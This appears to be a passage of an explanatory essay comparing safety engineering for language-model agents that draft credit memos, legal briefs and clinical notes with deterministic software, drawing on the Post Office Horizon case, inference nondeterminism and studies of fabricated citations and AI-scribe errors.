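# Safety engineering for language-model agents that write high-stakes documents, compared with deterministic software

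## Document-writing agents and what conventional software safety assumes

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce new text in response to its input. An agent is a language model run in a loop in which it can call tools (to open a file, search a database or do a calculation), read the results and decide what to do next. Lawyers, doctors, banks and governments now use agents to draft court briefs, clinical records, credit reports, audits and policy papers. People act on these documents, so an error can harm a person or an institution. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes a report Deloitte Australia prepared for the government that contained references to nonexistent works and a made-up court quotation, apparently produced by AI.

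Safety engineering means working out in advance how a system could do harm, and building it so that harm is rare and limited. It developed around aircraft, nuclear reactors and industrial plants. Most of its methods for software rely on two assumptions that hold less well for agents that write documents. The first is that the software is deterministic, meaning that it gives the same output whenever it has the same input and the same state (what it has stored from before, such as yesterday's account balances). The second is that somebody can write down what a correct output would be before the program runs.

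### From task to released document

The model in an agent only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, supplies its input, carries out its tool calls and enforces limits. If the model outputs a request to open a file, the harness either refuses or opens the file and adds its contents to the model's input for the next turn of the loop.

The process usually starts when someone gives the language model a task and source files. The model retrieves and searches the files, sometimes runs a calculation, and repeats these steps until it produces a draft. Ordinary code, a second language model, or both then check the draft. A named person reads it and either approves it or sends it back. Once approved, the document goes to the court, into the patient's record or before the lending committee, and other people begin to rely on it.

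An agent's loop can fail even when every output looks plausible. According to Pan and colleagues, the agent can choose the wrong tool, use stale stored information, skip a check or ask for human help too late. In their example, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the model presents it as current and a technician follows it, yet no single component appears to have failed.

In an invented example, a furniture maker asks a bank to lend it £2 million over five years, and the bank's agent writes the credit memo. The agent receives 12 source files: three years of audited accounts, the current year's management accounts, bank statements, a tax return, a cash-flow forecast, a valuation of the factory, a list of unpaid customer invoices, two existing loan agreements and the application itself. The memo makes 40 factual statements, including last year's revenue, the value of the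 factory and the date an older loan is due, and ends with a recommendation. A credit officer signs it, and the bank makes the loan. If the memo gives the older loan's due date as 2031 instead of the 2028 in the agreement, nothing in the memo will look odd, but the bank may have lent to a firm that will run out of cash in the second year.

### What safety engineering asks of software

Engineers call a defect in a system a fault, and a failure occurs when that defect makes the system deliver something wrong. Suppose a payroll program still holds last year's tax threshold. That is a fault, but it causes no failure until the program calculates pay for somebody whose earnings reach the threshold. A crash at that point would lead someone to investigate, but a neat payslip with the wrong figure is a silent failure, which means it triggers no crash, error message or other alarm.

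Conventional software safety starts with a written specification, which states what the program must produce for each kind of input and therefore what counts as a failure. According to Pan and colleagues, a claim about reliability has meaning only if it comes with a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions and documented evidence.

In hazard analysis, analysts start by listing the ways the system could hurt someone, then work back to the faults that could cause each one and rank them by likelihood and severity. This can be demanding. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US nuclear regulator models thousands of potential failure modes in reactors, and that the US aviation regulator works to a target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

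Testers then run the program on inputs for which the specification defines the correct output, and check that the program produces it. Once a version has passed, engineers record each change to it and repeat any tests whose results the change could affect.

The system should also have a safe state, a condition defined in advance that it falls back to when something goes wrong. A railway signal that loses its feed should show red. Rabanser and colleagues note that aviation and nuclear engineers often build in safe modes that take over once uncertainty passes a threshold. For a document, the obvious safe state is an unreleased draft with a note for a person on what remains unresolved. Pan and colleagues would score that as a success, because in their scheme an agent behaves reliably when it detects a gap in its support and abstains or passes the matter to a human.

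### Why "a sound analysis" is harder to specify than a tax calculation

A tax calculation suits these methods well. The law sets the rates and thresholds, so an accountant can work out the right answer for any income before the program runs, and a tester can then check the program's result against it to the penny. Tax law is also vague in places, but someone has to settle what it means there before a programmer can write the code.

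The same kind of specification can cover only part of the credit memo. It can require that every figure match a source file, that every ratio follow from the figures, and that the memo include a section on existing debt. Rules like these cover most of the 40 factual statements, but they don't determine which of the thousands of facts in the 12 files belong in the memo. Suppose one of the furniture maker's existing loan agreements forbids it to borrow more without the first lender's consent. A memo that omits this clause can contain 40 true statements and still lead the bank to make a bad loan. The bank could add a rule that memos must mention every such clause, but the next applicant will have a different problem, such as a single customer who accounts for half of sales or a lease about to end. Nobody could list every fact that matters to an application without first doing the analysis.

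The recommendation is even harder to check. Two experienced credit officers may read the same files, reason well, and still disagree about the loan. The outcome doesn't settle who was right, since sensible loans sometimes go bad and reckless borrowers sometimes repay. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer reached through invalid reasoning as a failure. That seems right for a credit memo, but evaluators then have to recognise valid reasoning, also without a table of right answers to check against.

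Hazard analysis mostly carries over from the engineers' list. The bank can write down the harms it fears, such as money it will not get back, a sound firm turned away, or a customer's records in the wrong hands, without knowing what the ideal memo would contain. It can also define a safe state to fall back to, but someone or something must still notice that a draft is bad, which requires some standard of correctness. Change control carries over as record-keeping. Retesting carries over least well. Pan and colleagues ask for it whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, because evidence from the old configuration may no longer hold. This is feasible for the checkable part of the memo. For the rest, the bank would need experienced officers to mark a sample of memos, and their marks would give only a statistical estimate that includes the officers' own disagreements.

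### The Post Office Horizon case

Bookkeeping is among the easiest kinds of office work to specify, yet a bookkeeping system contributed to one of the widest miscarriages of justice in Britain. In about September 1999 the Post Office, whose branches are mostly run by self-employed subpostmasters, began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu. The official Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the rollout that Horizon could show "illusory" losses in branch accounts. For years afterwards the Post Office maintained that Horizon's data was always accurate. It used that data to prosecute people in England and Wales from 2000 to 2013, and other authorities did the same in Scotland and Northern Ireland.

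Sir Wyn Williams, chair of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, estimates that about 1,000 people were convicted on Horizon evidence and about 10,000 are eligible for financial redress. Families attribute 13 suicides to Horizon's false shortfalls. Williams makes no definitive finding on the cause of those deaths but does not rule out the connection. Claimants had received about £1.44 billion by 31 January 2026, according to The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026). The Inquiry has so far published only this first volume, and later volumes will cover the detailed evidence on who knew what.

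A software fault in Horizon could cost a subpostmaster money because of how the accounts worked. Horizon logged every sale and delivery of cash, and calculated from these how much cash and stock a branch should hold. Every four or five weeks, the subpostmaster counted what was actually there. If the count was lower than Horizon's figure, the subpostmaster had to pay the difference, or ask for time to pay it, before the branch could begin its next trading period.

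Horizon's designers had built in safeguards. The High Court (2019) explained in the technical appendix to its judgment in a suit by subpostmasters that every customer's basket of transactions had to sum to zero before Horizon would record it. A package of updates had to either succeed completely or fail completely and leave the accounts untouched, which is the recommended kind of safe state. The exception was a transaction that had already had an irreversible effect outside the branch, such as a withdrawal from a customer's bank account. If the system failed at that point, the clerk had to follow a short recovery procedure. The court examined one case in which the recovery failed, so that the customer's account was right and the branch's was short.

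The design did not catch some other faults at all. Cash arrived at branches in barcoded pouches, and Horizon was supposed to check whether a pouch was already on the books before recording it. In 2010 the code for this check supplied the pouch's number under the wrong parameter name. Because of this fault, the query always came back empty, and Horizon treated every pouch as new. When staff processed one pouch at two counters at the same time, Horizon counted the cash twice. The resulting failure was a false shortage, because the branch appeared to have lost money that had never arrived.

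A second fault is named after the Dalmellington branch, where in 2015 a subpostmaster tried to transfer £8,000 to a part-time outpost. The software had not properly closed an earlier process after a forced log-out, so the delivery screen stayed live, and each further press of "enter" recorded the transfer again. Three extra presses turned £8,000 into £32,000. The error looked no different from a clerk's mistake. Fujitsu later found 112 potential cases since 2010. Post Office staff or the subpostmasters themselves had corrected 108 of them at the time, and the High Court found that no subpostmaster was finally left to pay for this fault. Even so, neither Fujitsu nor the Post Office knew until late 2015 that a software fault was causing the errors.

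The judge rejected the argument by the Post Office's expert witness that software errors would recur so often, and across so many branches, that someone would soon suspect them. Some faults occurred only in an unusual combination of circumstances, such as the speed of a clerk's keystrokes or an outage at a precise moment, and one of them went undiscovered for about five years although its effects appeared most weeks. The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) has 29 entries, some of which turned out not to be bugs or never affected branch accounts. One entry covers faults that earlier repairs had introduced. A 2007 software release disrupted the cash records of 49 branches before Fujitsu withdrew it.

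Courts accepted the records largely because the law presumed that a computer was working correctly unless someone could produce evidence that it might not have been. According to the UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on whether to change the law, this presumption replaced an earlier rule in 2000. Under that rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a party relying on a computer-produced document had to show that the computer was operating properly, or that any trouble had not affected the contents. Subpostmasters had no means of producing evidence that Horizon might be faulty because, as Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?* explains, the effects of the bugs were not readily observable from the counter. Safety engineers call such faults silent failures, and the presumption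 did not account for them. In Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, the lawyer Paul Marshall traces the presumption to a mistaken belief that most computer errors are apparent to the operator.

Determinism helped engineers diagnose faults once they looked. A Fujitsu engineer wrote up the two-counter case on 17 August 2010, and by 19 August the log contained the faulty parameter and the remedy. In the Dalmellington investigation, Fujitsu could search five years of files for duplicated pouch numbers because the fault left the same trace every time. But determinism could not make the balance correct. Given the same keystrokes, timing and stored data, Horizon would have computed the same false shortfall again, and a court might well have taken the matching results as confirmation.

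The bank would have less evidence for tracing an error in the credit memo. If the agent misread the due date in the loan agreement, a second run on the same 12 files might give the right date or a different wrong one. Either result would show the bank that something was wrong, which a rerun of Horizon would not have done. But the bank would have no misnamed parameter to correct and no duplicated number to help it find other memos with the same kind of mistake.

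## Why the same request can produce different documents

If the bank runs its agent twice on the furniture maker's 12 files, with the same instructions and model, it will usually get two different memos. Some of the difference is deliberate, because the software picks words partly at random. Some arises because the bank shares servers with the supplier's other customers. The agent's loop can then turn a small difference early in the run into a large one by the end. The supplier may also have changed something between runs.

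### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. If token $i$ has the score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1. $T$ is the temperature, and raising it makes the probabilities more even. The software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling, and adds it to the text. The model then computes new scores for the next position.

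Suppose the memo has reached the words "the older loan falls due in". The loan agreement gives 2028, but the cash-flow forecast assumes an unsigned extension to 2031, and the model assigns some probability to both years. For simplicity, suppose also that only three tokens have scores high enough to matter.

| Next token | Score | Probability at $T$ = 0.5 | at $T$ = 1 | at $T$ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
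| 2028 | 4 | 98.0% | 84.4% | 62.9% |
| 2031 | 2 | 1.8% | 11.4% | 23.1% |
| 2030 | 1 | 0.2% | 4.2% | 14.0% |

Even at a temperature of 0.5, random sampling produces a wrong year in about one memo in 50. If the memo contained 40 independent choices with the same probabilities, the model would pick the most likely option every time in only about 44% of runs. But most choices in a real memo are between phrasings that mean the same thing, so two runs will differ in wording far more often than in facts.

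Suppliers often remove unlikely tokens before the draw. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) that its software considers only the most probable tokens, up to a cutoff in their combined probability, typically 0.99 or 0.999. In the example, a cutoff of 0.99 at a temperature of 0.5 would remove the year 2030 but keep 2031.

A developer can remove the randomness in two obvious ways. The first is to fix the seed, the number from which the computer calculates its random draws, so that every run makes the same draws. The second is to set the temperature to zero. The formula cannot divide by zero, so the software takes the highest-scoring token every time. Not every supplier offers this second option. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave the temperature out of their requests,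 and some values return an error.

### Why temperature zero does not make a hosted model repeatable

Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum can change its result. For example, if a computer that keeps three significant digits adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a model's scores depend on a vast number of additions, so rounding can still affect them.

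A server processes requests from many customers together in batches because this uses its chips more efficiently. The small programs that run each operation on a chip, called kernels, split long sums into parts, and the fastest way to split them depends on the batch size. A different batch size can therefore change the order of addition, and with it the last digits of the tokens' scores. The same token usually still scores highest, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, their order can flip, and the model then continues from a different text.

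Many engineers had blamed the variation on the thousands of calculations that a chip runs at once, which may finish in an unpredictable order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, rejects this explanation. The kernels that generate text normally add numbers in a fixed order for a given batch size, so the server is deterministic in the sense that the same batch gives the same result every time. But the bank can still get different results from the same request, because the order can change with the batch size, which depends on how many other people are using the server. The bank can't see or recreate those conditions.

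Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct completions, and the most common appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", both of which are true.

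The company then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 short completions took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved kernel cut the deterministic version's time to 42 seconds.

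The Feynman completions first differed in a harmless phrase, but other traffic on the server can also change a model's final answer. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, tested for this effect on 1,319 school mathematics problems, at temperature zero and three levels of server load. For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, changing the load altered the text on 790 problems and the final answer on 33, while accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. So a bank that tracked only its agent's average error rate would not notice that other traffic on the server was affecting which applicants got faulty memos.

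### What serving software offers in 2026

Two widely used programs for running open models, vLLM and SGLang, now have deterministic modes. Both modes are off by default, and vLLM's is still in beta, according to its *Batch Invariance*. LMSYS, the group behind SGLang, tested its mode at launch in 50 trials where prompts of different lengths shared batches at random. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports up to 18 distinct outputs for one prompt length in normal mode and only one output in deterministic mode. SGLang's *Deterministic inference* explains that outputs can be repeatable even when the temperature is above zero, because a fixed seed makes the random draws repeatable.

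Slow speed has been the main obstacle to deterministic inference. LMSYS measured an average slowdown of about 34% and recommended its deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a further problem on shared servers, where a single deterministic request forces every other request in its batch onto the slower kernels. This cut the server's output by 56% in the paper's test.

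Xin and colleagues have since removed most of this slowdown. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation enters when the serving software chooses a kernel based on the batch. Their system, Detent, fixes the few values that determine this choice and keeps the fast kernels. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes. However, the outputs match only within one deployment. If the bank later moved the model to a different arrangement of chips, it might not be able to regenerate its old memos.

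A bank that rents a model from a supplier gets weaker assurances. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes repeating the same output from a fixed seed as a "best effort", not a guarantee. In its 2023 guidance, *Reproducible outputs with the seed parameter*, OpenAI offered developers a "system fingerprint", a code that changes when OpenAI reconfigures its servers. But Microsoft's *Reproducible output* warns users of OpenAI models on its cloud that responses can still vary when both the seed and the fingerprint match.

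### How an agent magnifies a small difference

A change from "Queens, New York" to "New York City" may have no further effect in a single answer, but in an agent, the token that changes may be part of a search. Suppose the model searches the furniture maker's loan agreements for "repayment date" in one run. The harness returns the page with the 2028 due date, and the model moves on to the valuation and drafts a memo that recommends the loan. In another run, the model searches for "lender's conditions" and gets the clause that forbids new borrowing without the first lender's consent. It then looks for a letter of consent, finds none, and drafts a memo that advises the bank to wait. The two memos give different advice, even though every statement in both may be true.

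Each tool result stays in the model's input for the rest of the run, so it affects both what the model looks for next and what it writes. The tools also add variation, since a web page or customer database may have changed between runs. Rabanser and colleagues include the similarity of action sequences across runs among their reliability measures, and note that varying sequences also complicate compliance audits.

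The bank can reduce this risk by having the harness always put the full text of both loan agreements into the model's input. The model may still overlook the clause, but a chance difference in a search term can no longer keep it out of the input.

Small differences in the request can have similar effects, even without any randomness. One credit officer may type "draft a credit memo for this application" and another "write up this loan request for the committee". A person would treat these as the same task, but the model produces different scores from the first token onwards because the inputs differ. Rabanser and colleagues test for this by rewording instructions without changing their meaning, such as replacing "cancel my subscription" with "end my plan", and comparing the agent's success rate before and after. They also vary incidental details of the data, such as field order and date format.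 A conventional loan system avoids differences in wording by giving both officers the same form, and a bank could do the same for its agent.

### Changes behind an unchanged model name

The supplier can change a model's output without changing the model's name. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's serving software degraded the output of several Claude models. One sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. Another fault occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. Anthropic acknowledged that its evaluations had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

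The software around the model can change too. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that affected Claude Code, its agent for programmers, while the underlying models kept their names. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company first lowered the default amount of reasoning and explained this to users in the product. It then introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for more than an hour. Finally, it added an instruction to keep answers short. Developers who called the models directly were unaffected. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), some users suspected Anthropic of weakening the model to save computing power for other projects, which the company denied.

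In both years, Anthropic at first had trouble telling the users' complaints apart from the normal variation in feedback. A customer would find this even harder. If the bank's memos get slightly worse in March, the cause could be a change at the supplier, a run of complicated applications or chance, and the bank can't tell which from a log that records only the model's name. The bank could run the same set of old applications every week and have officers mark the results, but it would need many memos to detect a small decline.

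### Reproducing and fixing faults

When a conventional program fails, an engineer tries to reproduce the failure, traces it to a line of code and changes that line. The engineer then adds a regression test, which repeats the failing case after every later change to check that the fault has not returned. For Horizon's pouch fault, the test would enter one pouch at two counters at the same time and check that the branch's books showed the cash only once.

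Race conditions are the well-known exception. Their effects depend on which of two processes acts first, so a failure may disappear when the engineer repeats the same steps. One of Anthropic's 2025 faults was also hard to reproduce. A fast, approximate method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, and the behaviour changed when engineers switched on their debugging tools. An earlier workaround had hidden the fault until Anthropic removed the workaround, believing the underlying problem was solved. The engineers eventually wrote a short piece of code that reproduced the error, and they replaced the approximate method, which contained the fault, with an exact one.

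A misread due date in a credit memo may not trace back to a specific line of code, so the bank's developers would probably add an instruction to the prompt, such as "check every repayment date against the signed agreement". They would then rerun the agent on the same loan application to check whether the error was gone. If the agent made this mistake in 5% of runs before the change, there would be a 36% chance of 20 runs in a row without it even if the new instruction did nothing.

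The instruction can also change other parts of the memo because it is part of the input for every later token. The model might cover dates more thoroughly and the firm's dependence on one customer less thoroughly. Anthropic's instruction about short answers had such a side effect. It limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more detail. The company tested it for several weeks and found no decline. After users complained, it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. Anthropic withdrew the instruction and now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to that prompt.

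Few banks could review enough memos to detect an effect that small. Suppose officers approve 80% of the agent's memos and a new instruction lowers this to 77%. To detect that drop by the usual statistical standards (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop), officers would have to review roughly 2,900 memos written with the instruction and another 2,900 written without it.

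The same instruction can also have a different effect on a new model. Anthropic's migration guide gives the example of "answer directly without deliberating", which Claude Fable 5.1 usually follows but which does not stop Claude Fable 5.2 from reasoning first at medium effort and above. The guide therefore advises developers to rerun their evaluations and review their old prompts when they switch models.

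### What full determinism would and would not give

If the bank could make its agent fully deterministic, it could replay any run. The replay would need the same model, chips and settings, and the harness would have to supply stored tool results instead of running new searches. An auditor could then regenerate the furniture maker's memo exactly and find the step where the wrong date entered. Xin and colleagues note that anyone with the same deployment could check an output bit for bit this way.

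Exact comparison would be just as useful for testing changes that should have no effect. If the bank updated its harness and gave the model the same inputs as before, every memo should be identical, and a single changed word would indicate a fault. The bank could run this test without credit officers or statistics. The test would be less informative for a new instruction, which can change the wording of every memo whether or not it improves any of them.

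Determinism would not make the memos accurate. If a memo contained an error, a rerun would repeat it, as with Horizon, and the bank would lose the warning it gets when two memos conflict. The bank could restore that warning by running the agent with several different seeds, and each run would still be repeatable.

Even if the same input always produced the same output, similar applications could get different answers. Rewording a request or changing a date's format creates a new input, and the output may change as much as it would have with a new random draw. Two furniture makers with almost identical accounts could get opposite recommendations on every run.

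## How false, missing and altered content enters a draft

Random sampling explains why two memos differ, but a memo can also be wrong in every run. Content errors fall into seven kinds with different causes, and all seven could occur in the furniture maker's credit memo.

| Error | Example in the credit memo |
|---|---|
| Fabricated source | The memo cites a survey of the furniture trade that does not exist. |
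| Real source misdescribed | The memo gives the factory's value as £3 million, but the valuer's figure was for the factory after a planned extension. |
| False quotation | The memo puts a sentence in quotation marks that appears nowhere in the loan agreement. |
| Uncertainty hardened into fact | The cash-flow forecast assumes an unsigned extension to 2031, and the memo gives 2031 as the due date. |
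| Omission | The memo leaves out the clause that forbids new borrowing without the first lender's consent. |
| Damage during editing | An officer asks for a shorter memo, and the agent changes a figure in a paragraph that it only had to move. |
| Weak analysis on correct facts | The memo reports the forecast and the firm's reliance on one customer, but never asks what happens to the forecast if that customer leaves. |

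### Fabricated sources

A fabrication is a source, quotation, figure or event that the model made up and presented as real. Many researchers call it a hallucination. Fabrication originates in the first stage of training, when the model learns to predict the next token in a vast collection of text. The collection contains many legal citations, so the model reliably learns that a citation consists of two party names, a volume, the abbreviation of a law report, a page and a year. But an obscure case may appear only once or twice, too seldom for the model to learn which page goes with which name. When the model drafts a brief, it can therefore produce a correctly formatted citation even if it hasn't learned the correct details for the case.

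Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher who tracks such errors in court, gives much the same explanation in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). Legal citations always follow the same format, so a model can easily fill in the template. *New sources of inaccuracy*, a framework for studying AI hallucinations, forecasts that the problem will last as long as models work by predicting the next token.

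Later training could teach a model to admit what it doesn't know, but the usual scoring discourages this, as Kalai and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of guessing a page number correctly can expect 0.1 points from guessing and none from admitting ignorance. Developers who train models on such scores, or use them to choose between versions, therefore favour the model that guesses.

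A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points and the model has a probability $p$ of being right, a guess earns on average

$$p - (1-p)\,c$$

This is positive only when $p$ is greater than $c/(1+c)$. With a penalty of three points, guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

Fabricated content has appeared in court orders. A federal judge in Mississippi issued an order temporarily blocking a state law that restricted teaching about diversity, equity and inclusion. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), the order cited an appeal decision that did not exist, quoted invented passages of the law and relied on declarations by fictitious people. The court acknowledged that a law clerk had used an AI tool but called the errors "clerical". In October 2026 an appeals court vacated the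 preliminary injunction in the case and ordered that the case be transferred to another judge.

Scientific papers are a good place to count fabrications because it is possible to check whether a reference exists. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references from 2025 were invented. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University led a separate audit of 500,000 papers, in which software compared the titles in 21.6 million references with publication databases. Spider's Web's *Cytują badania, których nie ma. Skala problemu poraża* (2026) reports that papers with suspect references rose from 6.3 per 10,000 in 2023 to 23 per 10,000 in early 2026. Two experts examined 400 of the suspect references and confirmed that 85.8% were fictitious. The audit could not establish how many of them came from AI, since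 authors also make mistakes.

Researchers tested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026 with prompts that had exposed 50 known traits of language models. The newest models almost never attributed information to a nonexistent academic source, and some never did, according to UA.News' *New AI models almost stop inventing academic references*. Topaz explains that invented references are still rising in published papers because more people probably use language models, and not always the newest ones. A bank that uses a current model should therefore see fewer invented sources than these audits suggest, unless its supplier routes some of the work to an older model.

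### Fabrications in court filings

Charlotin's database is the best-known record of fabrications in legal work. According to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, it lists decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI more than in passing and found or implied that a party had relied on made-up material. The database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). In October, Vaquill counted 885 US entries for people who represented themselves and 587 that involved lawyers. Most of the entries involving lawyers do not identify the AI tool.

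Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes a LawDistrict analysis of 3,609 errors in court filings. LawDistrict classed 53% as citations of nonexistent cases, 26% as misrepresentations of real cases and 20% as false quotations.

Charlotin does not think hallucinations are a major problem, and the database's recent figures appear to support him. It lists 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth so far. He attributes most of the decline to better models and tools. Legal Reader, by contrast, says the problem is accelerating, because the database had 574 US cases for the first half of 2026 and 526 for the whole of 2025. In Canada, a separate database run by Courtready lists 104 decisions for 2025 and 146 for January to September 2026, according to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par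 l'IA* (2026). Its total then grew from 258 to 284 in the six weeks to 4 November, which suggests no slowdown. In Britain, Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

The two readings of Charlotin's database are compatible, since cases could have risen steeply during 2025 and levelled off in 2026. But the decline within 2026 is uncertain, because many decisions enter the database late. In December 2025 the database held an estimated 712 decisions, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Subtracting the quarterly figures for 2026 from the November total leaves 944 decisions from before 2026, so about a quarter of those were added after the December count. A similar delay could account for the whole difference between the first and third quarters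 of 2026. The steep growth of 2025 has stopped, but it's too early to say that cases are falling.

All these counts are too low. The Volokh Conspiracy's *In One Day (Mar. 31), 17 U.S. Court Decisions* (2026) notes that many fabrications go unnoticed, that judges don't mention all the ones they notice, and that most US decisions come from state trial courts whose rulings are hard to search. Nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI, either. We therefore can't use the database to calculate the chance that a given draft contains a fabrication, the figure a law firm or bank would most want.

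### Misdescribed and misquoted sources

A search tool makes fabrication less likely because the model can cite the documents the tool returns. But the model can still misstate what a document establishes, perhaps because it received only an extract or because the argument it was drafting needed a particular conclusion. A court decision on a related question contains many of the right words, so the model will assign a high probability to a sentence that attributes the needed conclusion to it.

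Fabricated and misrepresented cases often appear in the same filing. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* records ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresentations of case law in *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that first drew wide attention to the problem. It also lists one fabricated decision and four misrepresented ones in *UK and R (Munir) v Secretary of State for the Home Department*, a British immigration case from November 2025. A clerk who checked only that each decision cited there existed would have missed the four misrepresented ones.

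A model can produce false quotations because it normally generates quoted text one token at a time, like the rest of the draft, instead of copying it as a word processor does. The quotation is usually accurate if the original is in the model's input. If the model has only a summary, or is relying on what it learned in training, it can attribute to a judge a plausible sentence that the judge never wrote. The report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government included a made-up court quotation of this kind.

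A model asked to correct a false quotation can produce another one. In a personal injury case in Louisiana, a law clerk found fabricated quotations in a lawyer's draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it. According to The Straits Times, the judge then found seven quotations that either did not appear in the cited decisions or misrepresented them, and in May 2026 he fined the lawyer. To correct a quotation, the model needs the text of the decision in its input, because without it the model generates new text instead of copying from the source.

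### Uncertainty hardened into fact

An AI scribe is a program that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the clinical note for a clinician to sign. Scribes are useful for studying content errors because their notes can be checked against the transcript. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. The consultations came from recorded British primary care with actors as patients, from US clinics and from scripts the researchers wrote. The scribes had no access to a patient record.

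The team used language models to find the errors. One model checked every note 12 times and proposed 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 passed its own filter for importance. Two models from different developers then read the note and the transcript, with instructions to refute each finding if they could defensibly do so. A third model settled disagreements. After this review, 618 findings remained, and 177 notes (31.3%) had at least one. Without invented identities and dates, which a patient record might have prevented, the rate was 24.8%.

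Two clinicians checked separate samples of these findings. One upheld 20 of 21 and the other upheld 12 of 12. But they also judged all 13 rejected findings in their samples to be genuine errors, so the strict procedure was probably discarding real mistakes. To test how much the standard mattered, Fox and colleagues reviewed 115 of the notes again with the same model and evidence but a more lenient instruction, which was to judge whether a reasonable reviewer would want the finding corrected before the note entered the record. Under this standard, 96.5% of the notes contained at least one error, compared with 27.8% under the strict procedure. A hospital comparing two suppliers' error rates would first need to know what each had counted as an error.

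Many of the errors presented something uncertain or unfinished as fact. In one consultation, an electrocardiogram (a recording of the heart's electrical activity) was still to be arranged with reception, but the note recorded it as performed in the clinic that day. In another, the clinician offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescriptions. In a third, the clinician suggested a thumb splint, then immediately changed to a wrist brace, but the note recorded that the patient had received the splint.

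Two of the three scribes also recorded histories taken by telephone as physical examination findings. During one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note contained an examination section describing the patient's rash. The researchers found errors of this kind in ten telephone consultations.

The form of a clinical note probably contributes to these errors, because it has a heading for the examination and most notes that a model learned from would have had findings there. Hedges are also easy to lose in a summary, because "I think" and "we might" are only a few words in a long conversation. In several cases the scribe filled a gap with an invented detail. When one patient's name was inaudible, the note called them "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug.

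In a more dangerous example, from a consultation about chest pain, the recording didn't capture the patient's answer about allergies, but the note listed a definite allergy to aspirin. Doctors give aspirin when they suspect a heart attack, so a doctor who later read the note might have withheld it. Similarly, the credit memo's 2031 due date is an assumption from the forecast that the memo presents as a term of the loan.

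### Omissions

An omission is a fact that the sources establish and the document needs, but that the document leaves out. An agent can omit a fact because it never retrieved it. For example, a search for "repayment date" can miss the clause about the first lender's consent. An agent can also omit a fact that is in its input. A memo must be far shorter than its 12 source files, so the model has to leave out nearly everything, and it can misjudge what matters to the reader.

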